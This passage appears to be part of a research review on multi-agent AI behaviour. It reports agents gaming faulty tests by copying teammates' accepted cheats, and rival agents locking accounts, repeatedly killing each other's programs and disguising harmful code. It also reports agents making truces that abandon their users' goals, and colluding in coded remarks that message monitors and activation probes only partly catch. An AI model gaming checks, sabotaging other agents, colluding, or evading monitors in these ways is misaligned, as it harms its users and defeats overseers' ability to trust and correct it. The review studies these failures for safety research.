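An agent that rejects everything, including the 87% of work that is correct, gets full marks on the test with short messages. The version in which the log can be sent provides more useful evidence. Trained agents accepted 92.3% of the work for which they had received the complete log, about the same as before. But in a third of all their verdicts, they still accepted work without a complete log, though some of those logs had arrived in a slightly altered format. PROVE also needs a rule that a program can check, so it would suit "approve this code only if the tests pass" better than "approve this report only if the argument is sound".

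### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can also learn bad behaviour from each other's work without any reward. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents whose weights stayed fixed. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced whatever the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

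Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. After seeing a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents may copy a cheat because the label suggests that cheating is allowed or because the code shows them how to pass, and both seem to contribute. When a added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The drop suggests that perceived permission matters, but most agents still copied. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Catching a cheat therefore offers limited protection if other agents can still read it.

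The effect persisted when Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself.

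Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings worked less well when a cheat was labelled as accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents still copied it, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

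Not every model is susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found a much weaker influence in teams with a planted teammate. Without monitoring, 70.0% of agents cheated alongside a cheating teammate, 64.3% alongside a silent one and 59.0% alongside an honest one. There was little room for an increase, since most agents cheated even alongside an honest teammate. The study found no clear spread among the other agents, but cheating had little chance to spread because they posted messages in only 9 of the 140 teams with a cheating teammate.

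### Agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic tested agents whose goals were incompatible from the start. Three copies of the same model had to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. They had four hours and wide control over the computers involved. The test included no training, so any adaptation took place in context.

Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. How the conflict ended depended on the model, with 120 episodes for each:

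| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most episodes ended by force or never settled |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most episodes settled within two hours |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce |

The 98% includes some truces in which a Mythos model first locked the other agents out, then reversed this and made peace. Anthropic concludes that greater ability does not by itself make agents more considerate, and that it lets them use force sooner.

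A truce can also be bad for the agents' users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to find the fastest version. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then gave up what their own users had asked for.

### Near-identical agents

Agents in Anthropic's other experiments conformed as its pricing agents had. In one, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. This was harmless, but conformity caused failures in other experiments. Agents sharing a system with limited capacity all resent their requests about 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment.

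Similar agents are also bad at catching one another's mistakes. Suppose five reviewers each misjudge 10% of the work and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, it is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

Discussion does not necessarily help a group of agents choose well. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also held private facts that together favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the other models' groups did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups that chose wrongly failed either to share the facts or to act on them.

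Anthropic expects less uniform behaviour outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and come from different companies.

### Can internal activity reveal collusion?

A monitor that reads only messages will miss collusion that the agents don't write down. An alternative is a *probe*, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes while producing text. Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen honest agent. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

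Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. They then tested the probes on a blackjack game in which colluders passed on information about the cards in coded remarks. The best method for each of four models scored 0.99 to 1.00. The probes worked only partly on collusion that arose without instructions. Such collusion is where a method other than reading what the agents write is most needed, because in one such setting the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

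Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, give a likely reason. In the earlier tests, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused. Rose and colleagues' type of probe could not tell colluders from refusers (0.46). A probe trained with refusers included scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once the instruction was removed from the model's input text. Removing it also gave the probe unfamiliar input, which may explain part of the drop.

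The activations seem to contain information about the decision itself. When every agent had the same instruction and chose freely whether to follow it, a probe trained on those choices later scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. Used as an alarm, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of other groups, the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts before the vote. If 1 group in 1,000 colluded, then among 100,000 groups the alarm would catch 45 of the 100 colluding groups and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real.

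In a more encouraging probe test, Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights without giving them any instructions, and their probes found these agents with a score of 0.995. However, the probes may have picked up some other trace of the training. The agents that skip each other's checks were neither instructed nor deliberately trained to collude, so they remain the harder test. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which a firm does not have when its agent deals with another company's.

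### From small games to real work

The small games are most useful for showing why a behaviour occurs. The reward for accepting unseen work, for example, depends on p and on how feedback works, so the same incentive should appear wherever a reviewer's score depends only on whether the work was right. The rate at which agents give in is less likely to carry over to other settings. In Shi, Zhang and Yang's game, it ranges from 14% of episodes for one model to 85% for another. Rankings of models can also reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites other work in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

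Some questions are hard to test outside a simple game. Cahyono also tried to test, in two simulated markets, whether collusion persists. But even new agents did not start out competing, so Cahyono could not tell a lasting habit of colluding from the models' normal behaviour.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can influence one another outside such games. One agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue, and agents used methods that others had posted. But OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and was using models with weakened refusals. Anderson also points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The incident therefore cannot show how much of the behaviour spread from agent to agent. Vaid could measure this spread by controlling which agents saw a cheat, but only for programming problems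 with one faulty test.
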